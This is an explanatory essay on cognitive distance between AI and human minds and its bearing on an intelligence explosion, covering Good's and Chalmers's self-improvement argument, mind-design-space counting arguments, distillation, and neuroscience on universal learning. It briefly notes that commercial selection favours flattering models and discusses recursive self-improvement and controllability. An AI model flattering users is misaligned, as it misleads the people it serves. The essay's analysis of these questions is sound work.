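# How different artificial minds are from human minds, and what the difference implies for an intelligence explosion

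## What are cognitive distance and an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do that work better, and ability rises faster and faster for a time. Cognitive distance is how much two minds differ in how they are built, what they have learned, or which things they do well and badly. It does not indicate which mind is more able. That difference is the capability gap, or how much more one mind, or one group of minds, can achieve than another.

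Writers on the future of AI often treat the cognitive distance between AI and humans as if it determined the gap in ability between them. One familiar argument is that a machine mind would be deeply unlike a human one and would therefore soon surpass it. Others argue that today's AI learns in a brain-like way from human culture, so it will stay near us and improve gradually. Both arguments depend heavily on how being unlike us relates to being far above us.

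### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers. Turing's colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, gave the standard statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

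That is quick, and the philosopher David Chalmers later slowed it down. With the steps that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied, the reasoning runs:

1. People build a machine that is better than any person at designing intelligent machines.
2. This machine can therefore design something better than the best that people can design.
3. But it is itself something that people designed. So it can design a machine better than itself.
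4. The new machine is a better designer again, and can repeat the step. If every machine does what it can, a series of ever more able machines follows.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation gained 10%, fifty generations would multiply the starting level of intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if a 10% gain in one generation made possible a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep rising without ever getting more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky,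 an AI theorist who has argued for the explosion since the 1990s, likewise took the key issue to be "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and forecasters have since tried to put those returns into equations.

The series ends in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. How long it takes is a separate question from whether it happens. Chalmers allowed decades for each stage, thought years not unreasonable, and noted that some would say days for the last one. Fast progress alone would not be enough to satisfy the claim as sceptics read it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the claim into three parts: a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history.

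Good thought it more likely than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date. It also does not depend on cognitive distance, because none of the four steps requires the machine to be unlike a person. Good expected people to build the first machine in their own image, and thought that only later machines, designed by machines, might work on principles he declined to guess.

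### Three ways of being different from us

"Different from us" can mean that a mind is built differently, is good at different things, or can do more or less overall. These differences don't always occur together, as an octopus, a pocket calculator and an imaginary fast thinker show.

The octopus differs in construction. Its ancestors and ours adapted to very different surroundings, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the resulting cognitive architecture is so unlike ours that people struggle even to understand what octopuses want. The cognitive distance is large, but humans are more capable on most tasks that people care about.

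A pocket calculator has an extremely uneven ability profile, since it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Such a profile does not require nonhuman mechanisms. A few people can name the weekday of any date across centuries, and they do it with human brains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore distinguish outward familiarity, where a system acts as we do, from inward familiarity, where it does so by the same mechanisms. A program could pass for a person in conversation but work in a wholly different way.

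Suppose a person thinks a thousand times faster than normal. Her brain has the same layout, talents and blind spots as before, so the cognitive distance is close to zero, but she can do forty years of thinking in about two weeks. The capability gap between her and her colleagues is enormous for work that needs only thought, and much smaller for work that requires waiting for a reply to a letter or for a crop to ripen. Chalmers would not count her as more intelligent, since he treats speed and intelligence as independent. Her speed does count toward the capability gap, which concerns what a mind can achieve.

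Overall level is the hardest of these notions to define. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has any single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no principled way to weight them. The definition of superintelligence avoids some of this problem, since a system that is better at virtually everything needs no weighting. An explosion also doesn't require general superiority at the start. Chalmers shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence", for any one capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems that have more of it. He suggests programming ability. Other skills then improve only to the extent that they correlate with that capacity. So a machine that is superb at AI research and poor at much else, somewhat as a calculator is lopsided, might be enough to start an explosion.

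A mind can also be alien in its goals. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) distinguishes this sense of "alien" from others. A system's goals matter a great deal for safety, but they are distinct from what it can do.

### How developers make a large language model

The argument today centres on large language models. Each begins as a neural network, a huge collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an immense stock of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, a procedure works out how every weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction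 that would have made the error smaller. Knowing some chemistry helps to predict what a chemist will write next, so the network learns a good deal of chemistry this way. The pretrained model can continue a text in almost any voice. On one current account, which Pierucci and colleagues describe, it has learned to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, often after writing out a long chain of reasoning. A person, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely.

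Nobody writes down the rules that the finished system follows. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed" and compares the study of these systems to neuroscience. Good came close to this description in 1965. He expected a very large artificial neural net with high linguistic ability, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and be taught like a child.

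Pretraining makes a model more like a human mind, because the model learns from the record of human thought. Reinforcement learning can make it less so, because it rewards any method that produces a correct proof or a working program, whether or not a person would have used that method.

### What difference might add

Good's argument, if it works at all, works even for machines that think just as people do, only faster or in greater numbers. Cognitive distance adds three further claims, each of which could be true without the others. Machines unlike us might be able to surpass us by more, might pass through the human range of ability faster, and might improve by steps that people can neither foresee nor follow.

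The case for more room above human intelligence starts from the fact that some human limits come from the human body. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that our neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and our heads about as large as they can be without making us top-heavy. A machine does not have to fit inside a skull. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein bunched together near the left end, and a long empty stretch to the right. He put the two humans almost together because their brains have the same parts. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. The diagram alone cannot settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky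 filled the empty stretch with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and conceded that this was generalising from fictional evidence. The existence of other designs, such as the octopus's, also does not show that any of them is better than ours.

The same picture underlies the claim that machines would pass through the human range quickly. If the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, then progress that took decades to cross the first would cross the second almost before anyone noticed. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes this inference. Good had reasoned similarly about money in 1962. He guessed that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the cost many times, but that a further small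 percentage would buy a baby Newton. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because reproduction was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that for double the cost, the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. These arguments assume that the human range is narrow on whatever scale machines climb. If machines climb many scales at once, at different rates, there may be no single moment when they cross the human range.

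Steps that people cannot foresee and steps that they cannot follow are separate worries. A new principle might produce a sudden jump without warning, even if people could understand it well afterwards. Or people might become unable to follow the process. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines human observers outside an accelerating society of software minds. For a while they make recordings and study them in slow motion, falling further behind. Later even that fails, partly because perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise. Much of this opacity comes from speed, and a society of fast but otherwise ordinary human minds would produce it too. Only a stronger possibility, which Pierucci and colleagues raise, depends on the machine being unlike us internally: a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

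### Where AI stands in December 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. Sixteen years later, machines can already do parts of AI research, and they do some of those parts better than experts.

The best measurement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It set eight open-ended problems of the kind AI laboratories work on, such as curating training data. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so that only judgement differed. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times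 as efficient with computation as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computation it took, has doubled about every fifteen months throughout.

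*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports company figures showing that, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of their own. This ratio measures effort, not results. OpenAI also judged that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its successors with little human help, and Pachocki strongly expects the current pace of progress to continue into that stage.

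More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can do that work, because they gave every model a predefined problem and chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to check.

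## Does the size of the space of possible minds tell us what AI will be like?

In a 1984 paper, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds, which covers every way a mind could be built. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. Humans occupy very little of this space, but we can't conclude from this that an AI will probably be very different from us without some account of what determines the kind of mind it has.

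### From Sloman to Yudkowsky

Sloman cared more about the structure of the space of possible minds than about its size. According to *The Universe of Minds* (2014), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Sloman's 1984 paper held that the space has many breaks, and rejected both a smooth continuum and a single sharp line between things with minds and things without. In Sloman's view, abilities such as putting off a goal, modeling other agents and reprogramming oneself each divide the space differently.

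Later, Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, described a "niche space" alongside the space of designs, where a niche is a set of requirements that a design has to meet. No design is best in the abstract, and life on Earth shows that many different ones can succeed. Sloman also asked which routes lead from one design to another. A frog's egg can become a frog within one lifetime, but he suspected that no change to its surroundings would turn it into a giraffe. So a design can be possible but unreachable from a given starting point.

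Yudkowsky used the idea differently in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. People kept asking him what artificial intelligences would be like, and he called this a trick question because, in his view, AIs are not a natural class. Humans are one because they all have the same brain architecture, and they even share some molecular machinery with plants. But any two AI designs, he wrote, "might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia".

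Yudkowsky's map of possible minds shows all humans as a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people. A wider region contains whatever those minds might grow into, and beyond it are all other possible minds. The whole map is part of a larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection, a process that designs complicated things but isn't a mind.

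Yudkowsky then considered only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about enough for a neural network with 125 billion weights at eight bits each. Every bit can be 0 or 1, which gives roughly 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. So a claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has that many chances to be true. He advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. He thought people make such claims mainly because they imagine themselves in the machine's place and assume it would do what they would do.

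### What the count establishes

The argument works well against universal claims, but the number of possible minds matters less than it seems to. A large number means there are many candidates for a counterexample, but it doesn't show that any of them is one. Some universal claims hold however many minds there are. For instance, no mind with a trillion bits of memory can reliably memorise two trillion random bits. For claims about behaviour, however, a counterexample is usually easy to invent. Suppose someone claims that any machine able to do physics will keep gathering knowledge for as long as it can. A programmer could refute this by making such a machine stop for good after it solves ten problems.

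Forecasting is different, because it needs probabilities. The probability that the next AI has some property X is a sum over all the minds *m* that have X:

P(X) = Σ p(m)

Here p(m) is the probability that developers build mind m. It clearly differs between minds, because nearly all strings of a trillion bits are noise that nobody will train or sell. If p(m) were the same for every mind, the sum would equal the fraction of minds that have X, and counting would give the answer.

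*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general pattern. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The argument then depends on whether there is such a reason. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares the pattern to a creationist argument about proteins. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and hardly any of them do anything useful. Creationists conclude that working proteins could not have arisen without a designer. Their count may be right, but natural selection keeps sequences that work and varies them, rather than drawing sequences at random.

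Critics of counting cite a parallel case from machine learning. A large network can often fit its training examples with an enormous number of different weight settings, most of which would give arbitrary answers on new examples. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples, because training reaches some settings much more readily than others. Someone who only counted settings would wrongly predict that the networks memorise their examples and fail at everything else. The AI researcher Nora Belrose notes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, roughly those whose output changes slowly as the input changes.

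One reply is that the count was still a sensible place to start. Somebody who knew nothing about how networks train should have given memorisation a substantial probability, then dropped the idea when the results came in. That seems right, but it justifies counting only for people with no other information, and forecasters of AI know a good deal about the training methods, the data and what customers will pay for. The parallel is also limited, because the fact that networks cope with new examples does not show that they do so in the way people would.

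Yudkowsky's essay mostly avoids predicting what AI will be like from the space of possible minds. He told readers to ask instead what happens as a result of a mind's particular makeup. A later restatement, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, uses a billion yes-or-no design choices in place of the trillion bits. It allows that one may still ask what most designs are like, but adds that even if most seem to have a property we dislike, there may be an unusual design without it.

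Critics say people tend to draw the stronger conclusion anyway. Belrose makes this charge about a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Belrose says people defend the claim that every combination is logically possible, then act as if they had shown that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems we actually build. Defenders answer that the thesis was only ever a claim about possibility. If so, we need a further argument to draw any conclusion from it about the next model from a particular laboratory.

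### Why "most minds" is hard to define

Even the statement that most possible minds are unlike ours is less clear than it sounds, as Yampolskiy's formal treatment helps to show. He treats minds as programs. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which is also a whole number, so each mind corresponds to a number. There are infinitely many minds, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the favourite to N+1, and keep repeating this. The set is also countable, because whole numbers can in principle be written out in a list.

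In an endless list, "most" has no fixed meaning because proportions depend on the order of the list. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even in the usual order, but only a third seem to be if the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Possible minds can't all have equal probabilities either, because the total would be zero if each probability were zero and infinite if each were above zero. For the total to be one, somebody has to choose to give some minds more weight than others.

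Belrose also made this objection in a debate about pausing AI development. When an opponent called mind-space enormously broad, Belrose asked, "How have you established a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary?" A measure is a rule that assigns a size to each region of a space. Yudkowsky's cap of a trillion bits makes the set finite, so its members can again be counted, but they are descriptions of minds rather than distinct minds. A design that leaves eight billion of its bits unused appears 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> times, once for each way of filling them, while a design that needs every bit may appear only once. Giving every description the same probability therefore makes some minds far more likely than others.

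We can't avoid choosing a measure by saying that almost any measure would give humans a tiny share. "Almost any" depends on a way of counting measures, and we would have to choose that too.

Yampolskiy's proof also shows that an infinite space of minds can be full of near-duplicates. The minds in it differ only in their favourite number. A second version adds a delay after each step of a computation, a nanosecond in one mind, two in the next and so on, which gives minds of very different speeds with the same problem-solving ability. Yampolskiy still expected most possible minds to be inhuman and dangerous to put in charge of people, but he left the probability distribution of minds across the space, and the effect of evolution and design choices on it, to a future field he proposed to call "intellectology".

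### Does training keep AI in a small region?

Yudkowsky had described a giant sphere of minds with all the humans in one tiny corner. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope called this picture extremely misleading, because the distribution of real data in many dimensions almost never looks like a sphere. For example, a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 dots is a point in a space with a million dimensions, one for the brightness of each dot. Choosing the brightnesses at random practically always produces static. Photographs of anything recognisable lie in a thin, twisted region, and locating a photograph within that region would take far fewer than a million numbers. Mathematicians call the count of numbers needed the region's intrinsic dimension.

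Pope thinks that the powerful minds people could build soon also occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, because few ways of learning work well. Researchers had tried evolving network designs, training networks to train other networks, and letting networks edit their own weights. These mostly did worse than the ordinary method, which combines a lot of prediction with a little training by reward. Pope holds that the brain learns in much the same way, although the people who developed the method were mostly not trying to copy the brain. He adds that the available data narrow the range further, since people wrote nearly all the text that developers can train on.

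He cites two experiments. In one, researchers joined parts of networks from separate training runs, and the combined networks worked. In the other, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. Both results suggest that networks with similar designs and similar training data end up much alike. Neither experiment compared a network with a brain, so the results are better evidence that AI systems will resemble one another than that they will resemble us. They are still evidence against the petunia remark, at least for systems from the same era trained on the same kind of data.

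A defender of Yudkowsky can accept the geometrical point. Suppose the region of realistic minds has 40 intrinsic dimensions, and humans all have the same value on 37 of them and differ only on the other three. Humans are then still a small clump, and an AI could differ from every one of them on all 37. A thin region can also be very long, just as a railway covers almost none of a continent but can run for thousands of kilometres.

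Pope answered that the data matter much more than the design of the network or the details of the learning method. If he is right, training on human writing can give a system values and behaviour close to people's, even if it works differently inside. He conceded that a language model's training text is still hugely different from whatever the brain learns from, and he was surprised that the method had worked as well as it had. The dispute therefore depends on how strongly human text pulls a network towards human ways of thinking, not on the geometry of the space of possible minds.

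### The distillation argument

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, thinks the pull is strong enough to make the width of mind-space "completely irrelevant". His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone wants to copy a group of neural networks but can't look inside them. They have many examples of what went into the networks and what came out, often incomplete.
2. They can train a new network on those examples until it gives much the same outputs as the originals. This technique is distillation, and it works surprisingly well.
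3. Human brains are neural networks, and text is part of their output. Much of what people write responds to something else in writing, so the internet holds some of the inputs too.
4. Training a language model on the internet is therefore distillation with human minds as the originals, and the model should come out as a partial copy of them.

If this is right, it gives a reason, missing from the counting argument, for p(m) to be high in one neighbourhood and negligible almost everywhere else. Cannell says that he and others used this reasoning to predict, well in advance, that language models would share many human biases and quirks. He notes that the models of 2023 wrote poems and code but had trouble multiplying large numbers, as people do, and that they responded to flattery. Researchers have since made many more measurements of how far this likeness goes. However, a shared weakness only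 suggests a likeness, because it can have different causes. For example, people lose track of the digits they are carrying, while a network may fail because it has seen few worked multiplications.

In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the argument gives a reason to expect outward familiarity, in how a model behaves, and a weaker reason to expect inward familiarity, in how it works inside. This is because distillation rewards a network for matching an output, and there may be many ways of producing the same output. The weaker reason still counts, because the most efficient way for a student network to match its teacher on millions of varied inputs may be to compute something like what the teacher computes. How often that happens is an empirical question.

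The copy is also incomplete. Engineers who distil one network into another can choose the inputs and run the original as often as they like, but nobody can do this with the author of a web page. The page records the author's words but leaves out the drafts, most of the thinking and what the author was looking at. Some human text also isn't really about people. A network that learns to predict a table of planetary positions, for example, has learned something about planets.

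A language model also learns from the writing of millions of people. Cannell puts human thought at about ten tokens a second, a token being a word or a piece of one. Over thirty years, which he treats as a human "training run", that comes to roughly ten billion tokens. He estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might have trained on a thousand such lifetimes. He wrote that it had far more knowledge than any one person but still seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. A network trained on that much human writing may resemble each of the writers in style and habits but have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that none of them had. The argument is also consistent with such a system starting from human writing and becoming much more capable than the people who wrote it.

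Cannell accepts that distillation alone does not strongly imply that AI will share our aims, and he says that AI is dangerous because "we are dangerous". He still claims that distillation defeats the argument that AI will have alien aims by default. That is plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text, but developers go on to train their models further.

### The pressures that shape animals and models

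In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, starts from the training pressures and reaches a view closer to Yudkowsky's. He describes animal intelligence as a single point in the space of minds, or a little cloud, because one very specific kind of pressure produced all of it. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection has given it fear, anger and disgust, and drives for status, power and reproduction. Social animals also use much of their brainpower to work out what others are thinking and keep track of friends and rivals.

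Language models have been through none of this. Most of their training signal comes from imitating text. Reinforcement learning then encourages them to infer the task the developers intended, because doing so earns reward. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones that people come back to, which favours flattery. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution. He also notes that we know the learning algorithm for language models but not the brain's, and that animals learn continuously, while a typical model starts each session from the same fixed weights and retains nothing afterwards. But Karpathy thinks the difference in objective matters most, because it determines where a system ends up after enough optimisation.

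He uses the same reasoning to explain why models are so uneven. He argues that failing at any task in the wild can mean death, so animals face strong pressure to be competent at everything, while a language model faces no such penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". This is overstated, because selection only favors the abilities that an animal's niche demands. Human abilities look well-rounded partly because we judge them by tasks that humans set. The argument holds up better in Sloman's terms. Animals and language models have had to meet different sets of requirements, so it would be odd if they had the same strengths and weaknesses.

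Karpathy calls models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but says the picture is muddled because they have learned from so much that humans made. Cannell could agree with that, but the two disagree about whether the data or the objective shapes a model more as training goes on. If the data matter most, as Pope and Cannell think, a model should still think in a recognisably human way after heavier training by reward. If Karpathy is right about objectives, models should become less like us as reward takes up more of the training, probably fastest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

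AI that builds AI would complicate this further. A model trained on text written by an earlier model is distilling that model, so it picks up human habits only to the extent that the earlier model has them.

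## How much of the human mind is built in, and how much is learned?

Pope and Cannell expect an AI's training data to shape it more than its design does. They think much the same is true of people, a claim neuroscientists can test. If evolution built most of the human mind out of machinery for particular jobs, an AI without that machinery can share our ways of thinking only by learning them from traces in human writing. If a general learning method builds most of the mind during childhood, a machine with a similar method and upbringing might end up with a mind close to ours.

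### Two accounts of the brain

Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby popularised it from about 1990. They described the mind as a "crowded zoo" of programs for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. On this view, learning mostly adjusts existing programs.

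The rival view is that the brain is a universal learner, a system with little built in that uses a general learning method to acquire almost any skill from data. This view goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same layered structure everywhere. Every patch may therefore process its inputs in the same basic way, and visual cortex may be visual only because the eyes are connected to it. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, extended this idea to the whole brain. In his account, evolution supplies the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout of connections and a small library of simple circuits, and the rest is learned from experience. He put the cultural share of the adult mind at 99.999%.

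The two views lead to different expectations about AI. If evolved modularity is right, engineers must either design a counterpart for each human module or find some other route to intelligence, and they have little reason to reproduce our particular mechanisms along the way. Many human biases would then be peculiar to us. If Cannell is right, the easiest AI to build is a general learner like the brain, and it could by default end up near us because it runs a similar method on similar data. Many biases would be things that people have learned, or have failed to learn, and a machine with the same education might share them. (Whether a universal learner could come to understand everything is a separate question.)

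The most obvious evidence for modularity is that each region of the brain does much the same job in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but otherwise well. One commenter challenged Cannell with this evidence. The universal learning hypothesis can explain it reasonably well. Nerve fibres from the eyes arrive at the same place in all of us, so people should learn the same skills in the same places, and damage destroys a learned skill as surely as an innate one. For example, literate people recognise written words with much the same patch of cortex, even though writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a reading module.

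The commenter's other point, that many mammals show complicated behaviour from birth, is harder to answer. Cannell replied that small-brained, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning and rely more on older parts of the brain. A rabbit, for instance, depends much less on its cortex for movement than a large primate does. That may be so, but Cannell is still conceding that evolution can build complex behaviour into a brain. We need experiments to find out how much of it remains in human brains.

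### Light in the auditory cortex

The experiment that did most to popularise the idea of the universal learner used ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested how auditory cortex develops when it receives signals from the eyes. In one-day-old ferrets, they cut off the supply of sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end. Some of those fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and its normal connections carried visual signals to auditory cortex, which the surgery had left intact.

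When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them moving stripes. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together, forming an orderly map. The cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but their map was cruder, with about 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which the preferred angles rotate) per square millimetre, against 4.5 in visual cortex. The pattern of long-range connections between cells was somewhere between the usual auditory and visual patterns. Mriganka Sur, who led the work, told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than normal visual cortex.

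In a companion experiment, also from 2000, Sur's laboratory tested whether ferrets could see with such a map. The researchers rewired the ferrets on only one side of the brain and trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds. They then presented lights that only the rewired pathway could pick up. The ferrets gave the response for light, whereas they should have given the response for sound if auditory cortex always produced something like hearing. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. The ferrets could also use the new pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than with normal vision.

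Cannell also cites two studies of people. In the first, by Vuillerme and colleagues in 2009, people learned to use sensory feedback delivered to the tongue. Similar devices can give blind people rough vision by turning a camera's picture into a pattern of weak electrical pulses on the tongue. In the second, Thaler and colleagues in 2011 scanned the brains of two blind people who were expert at finding their way by clicking with their mouths and listening for echoes. They processed the echoes largely with cortex that sighted people use for seeing. The study was small, but its result fits much other work on blindness.

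The tongue finding is the weakest of these as evidence for a universal learner. It shows that people can extract a picture from an unfamiliar channel, but the ordinary cortex for touch might be processing the signal. Cannell nevertheless told his critic that the three findings together were "decisive" against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex.

### The case against reorganisation

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023) re-examined the classic studies and concluded that none of them shows cortex taking on a new function. They accept that brains change with experience and that connections grow stronger and weaker, but they deny that a region can switch to a different kind of work. They count a region as reorganised only if it receives input that it does not receive in a normal brain, it performs a computation that it does not normally perform,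 and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

A study of mice illustrates what they think happens instead. Each of a mouse's main whiskers has its own cluster of cells in the cortex for touch. If a stroke destroys one cluster, the usual theory predicts that cells in the neighbouring clusters will start responding to its whisker. Researchers who tracked the cells after such a stroke did not see this. Some of the neighbouring cells had already responded to that whisker before the stroke. When the researchers plucked out the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to depend on this one, those responses became stronger. Someone who labelled each patch of cortex by the whisker it responded to most strongly would have seen the label change, even though no cell had started responding to a new whisker.

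Makin and Krakauer find the same pattern in much of the literature. When a baby has a stroke in the left half of the brain, language can develop in the right half, but the right half already takes part in language in healthy people. Recovery from strokes around birth is often poor, which would be surprising if young cortex could do any job. Cats born deaf detect movement, and objects at the edge of vision, better than hearing cats do, and cooling certain higher auditory areas removes this advantage. But those areas normally locate sounds, so they may still be locating things, using sight instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex does not affect the deaf cats' vision, while in a related experiment cooling a visual area abolished performance in both deaf and hearing cats.

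Blindness matters most for Cannell because it includes the case of echolocation. Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer distrust that result, partly because the pulses did more harm there than over the cortex for touch, which everyone agrees is active during braille reading. They also point out that the clearest responses are in higher visual areas, which seem to keep processing the same kind of information. For example, an area that responds in sighted people when they see bodies responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand. Sighted people who learn braille also read it using the "visual" area for written words. An echolocator might likewise be using a region that always processed the layout of space but favoured input from the eyes.

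The ferret results are harder for Makin and Krakauer to dismiss. They grant that the input and the map of angles were both new, though surgeons had to force the input. But they object that in the behavioural test the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require the map.

That objection is only partly right, because the ferrets also told coarse stripes from fine ones, which takes more than noticing a light. But no one showed that they used the map of angles. Visual input may also have been less foreign to the auditory cortex than it seems. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some cells in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets respond to light, although Sharma and colleagues saw no visual activity when they imaged the primary auditory area of two normal animals.

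Makin and Krakauer think the ferret experiment worked because the primary areas for sight and hearing have similar circuits, which process any input in similar ways. This is close to what Mountcastle proposed, but they doubt that it applies to the whole cortex. They ask whether the experiment would have worked if the surgeons had sent the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is built differently. So their review is a strong argument against the idea that any region can do any job, but a much weaker one against the idea that several regions learn in the same way.

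### Blind adults, newborns and amputees

Later work has strengthened their case for adults. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed three people who were about to lose an arm. Earlier studies had compared amputees with other people, so they couldn't show what an amputee's brain had looked like before the amputation. The researchers scanned each person twice before the operation and several times afterwards, for up to five years in one case. During the scans, the participants moved their fingers and lips, and after the operation they moved the phantom fingers they could still feel. A program trained on the scans from before the operation to recognise which finger was moving still did far better than chance on the later ones. Contrary to the textbook account, the brain area for the lips had not spread into the area for the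 missing hand.

This is weak evidence about where the map came from, because an adult has had decades to learn a map of the hand, and a learned map can be stable too. Schone and colleagues mention that other researchers have seen remapping in children.

The strongest replies to Makin and Krakauer concern people born blind. *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (Saccone, Tian and Bedny, 2024) argues that young cortex can take on a wide range of functions, and bases this mainly on evidence about higher thought. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond more to grammatically complex sentences than to simple ones, and also respond to the difficulty of sums. Those with stronger responses to grammar do better on grammatical tasks. The effects tend to be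 weaker in people who lost their sight as adults. Locating something by sound is similar enough to locating it by sight for one circuit to do both, but parsing a sentence is not obviously similar to anything that visual cortex does in sighted people.

Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as a fair test of reorganisation in the strict sense. They say that stronger versions of old inputs do not seem enough to explain these responses, but they do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. The route the signals take is also uncertain. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* sets out two proposals. Existing connections from other parts of the cortex may grow stronger, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. Or connections from the thalamus that vision normally crowds out in infancy may survive without it, which would be closer to a new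 input.

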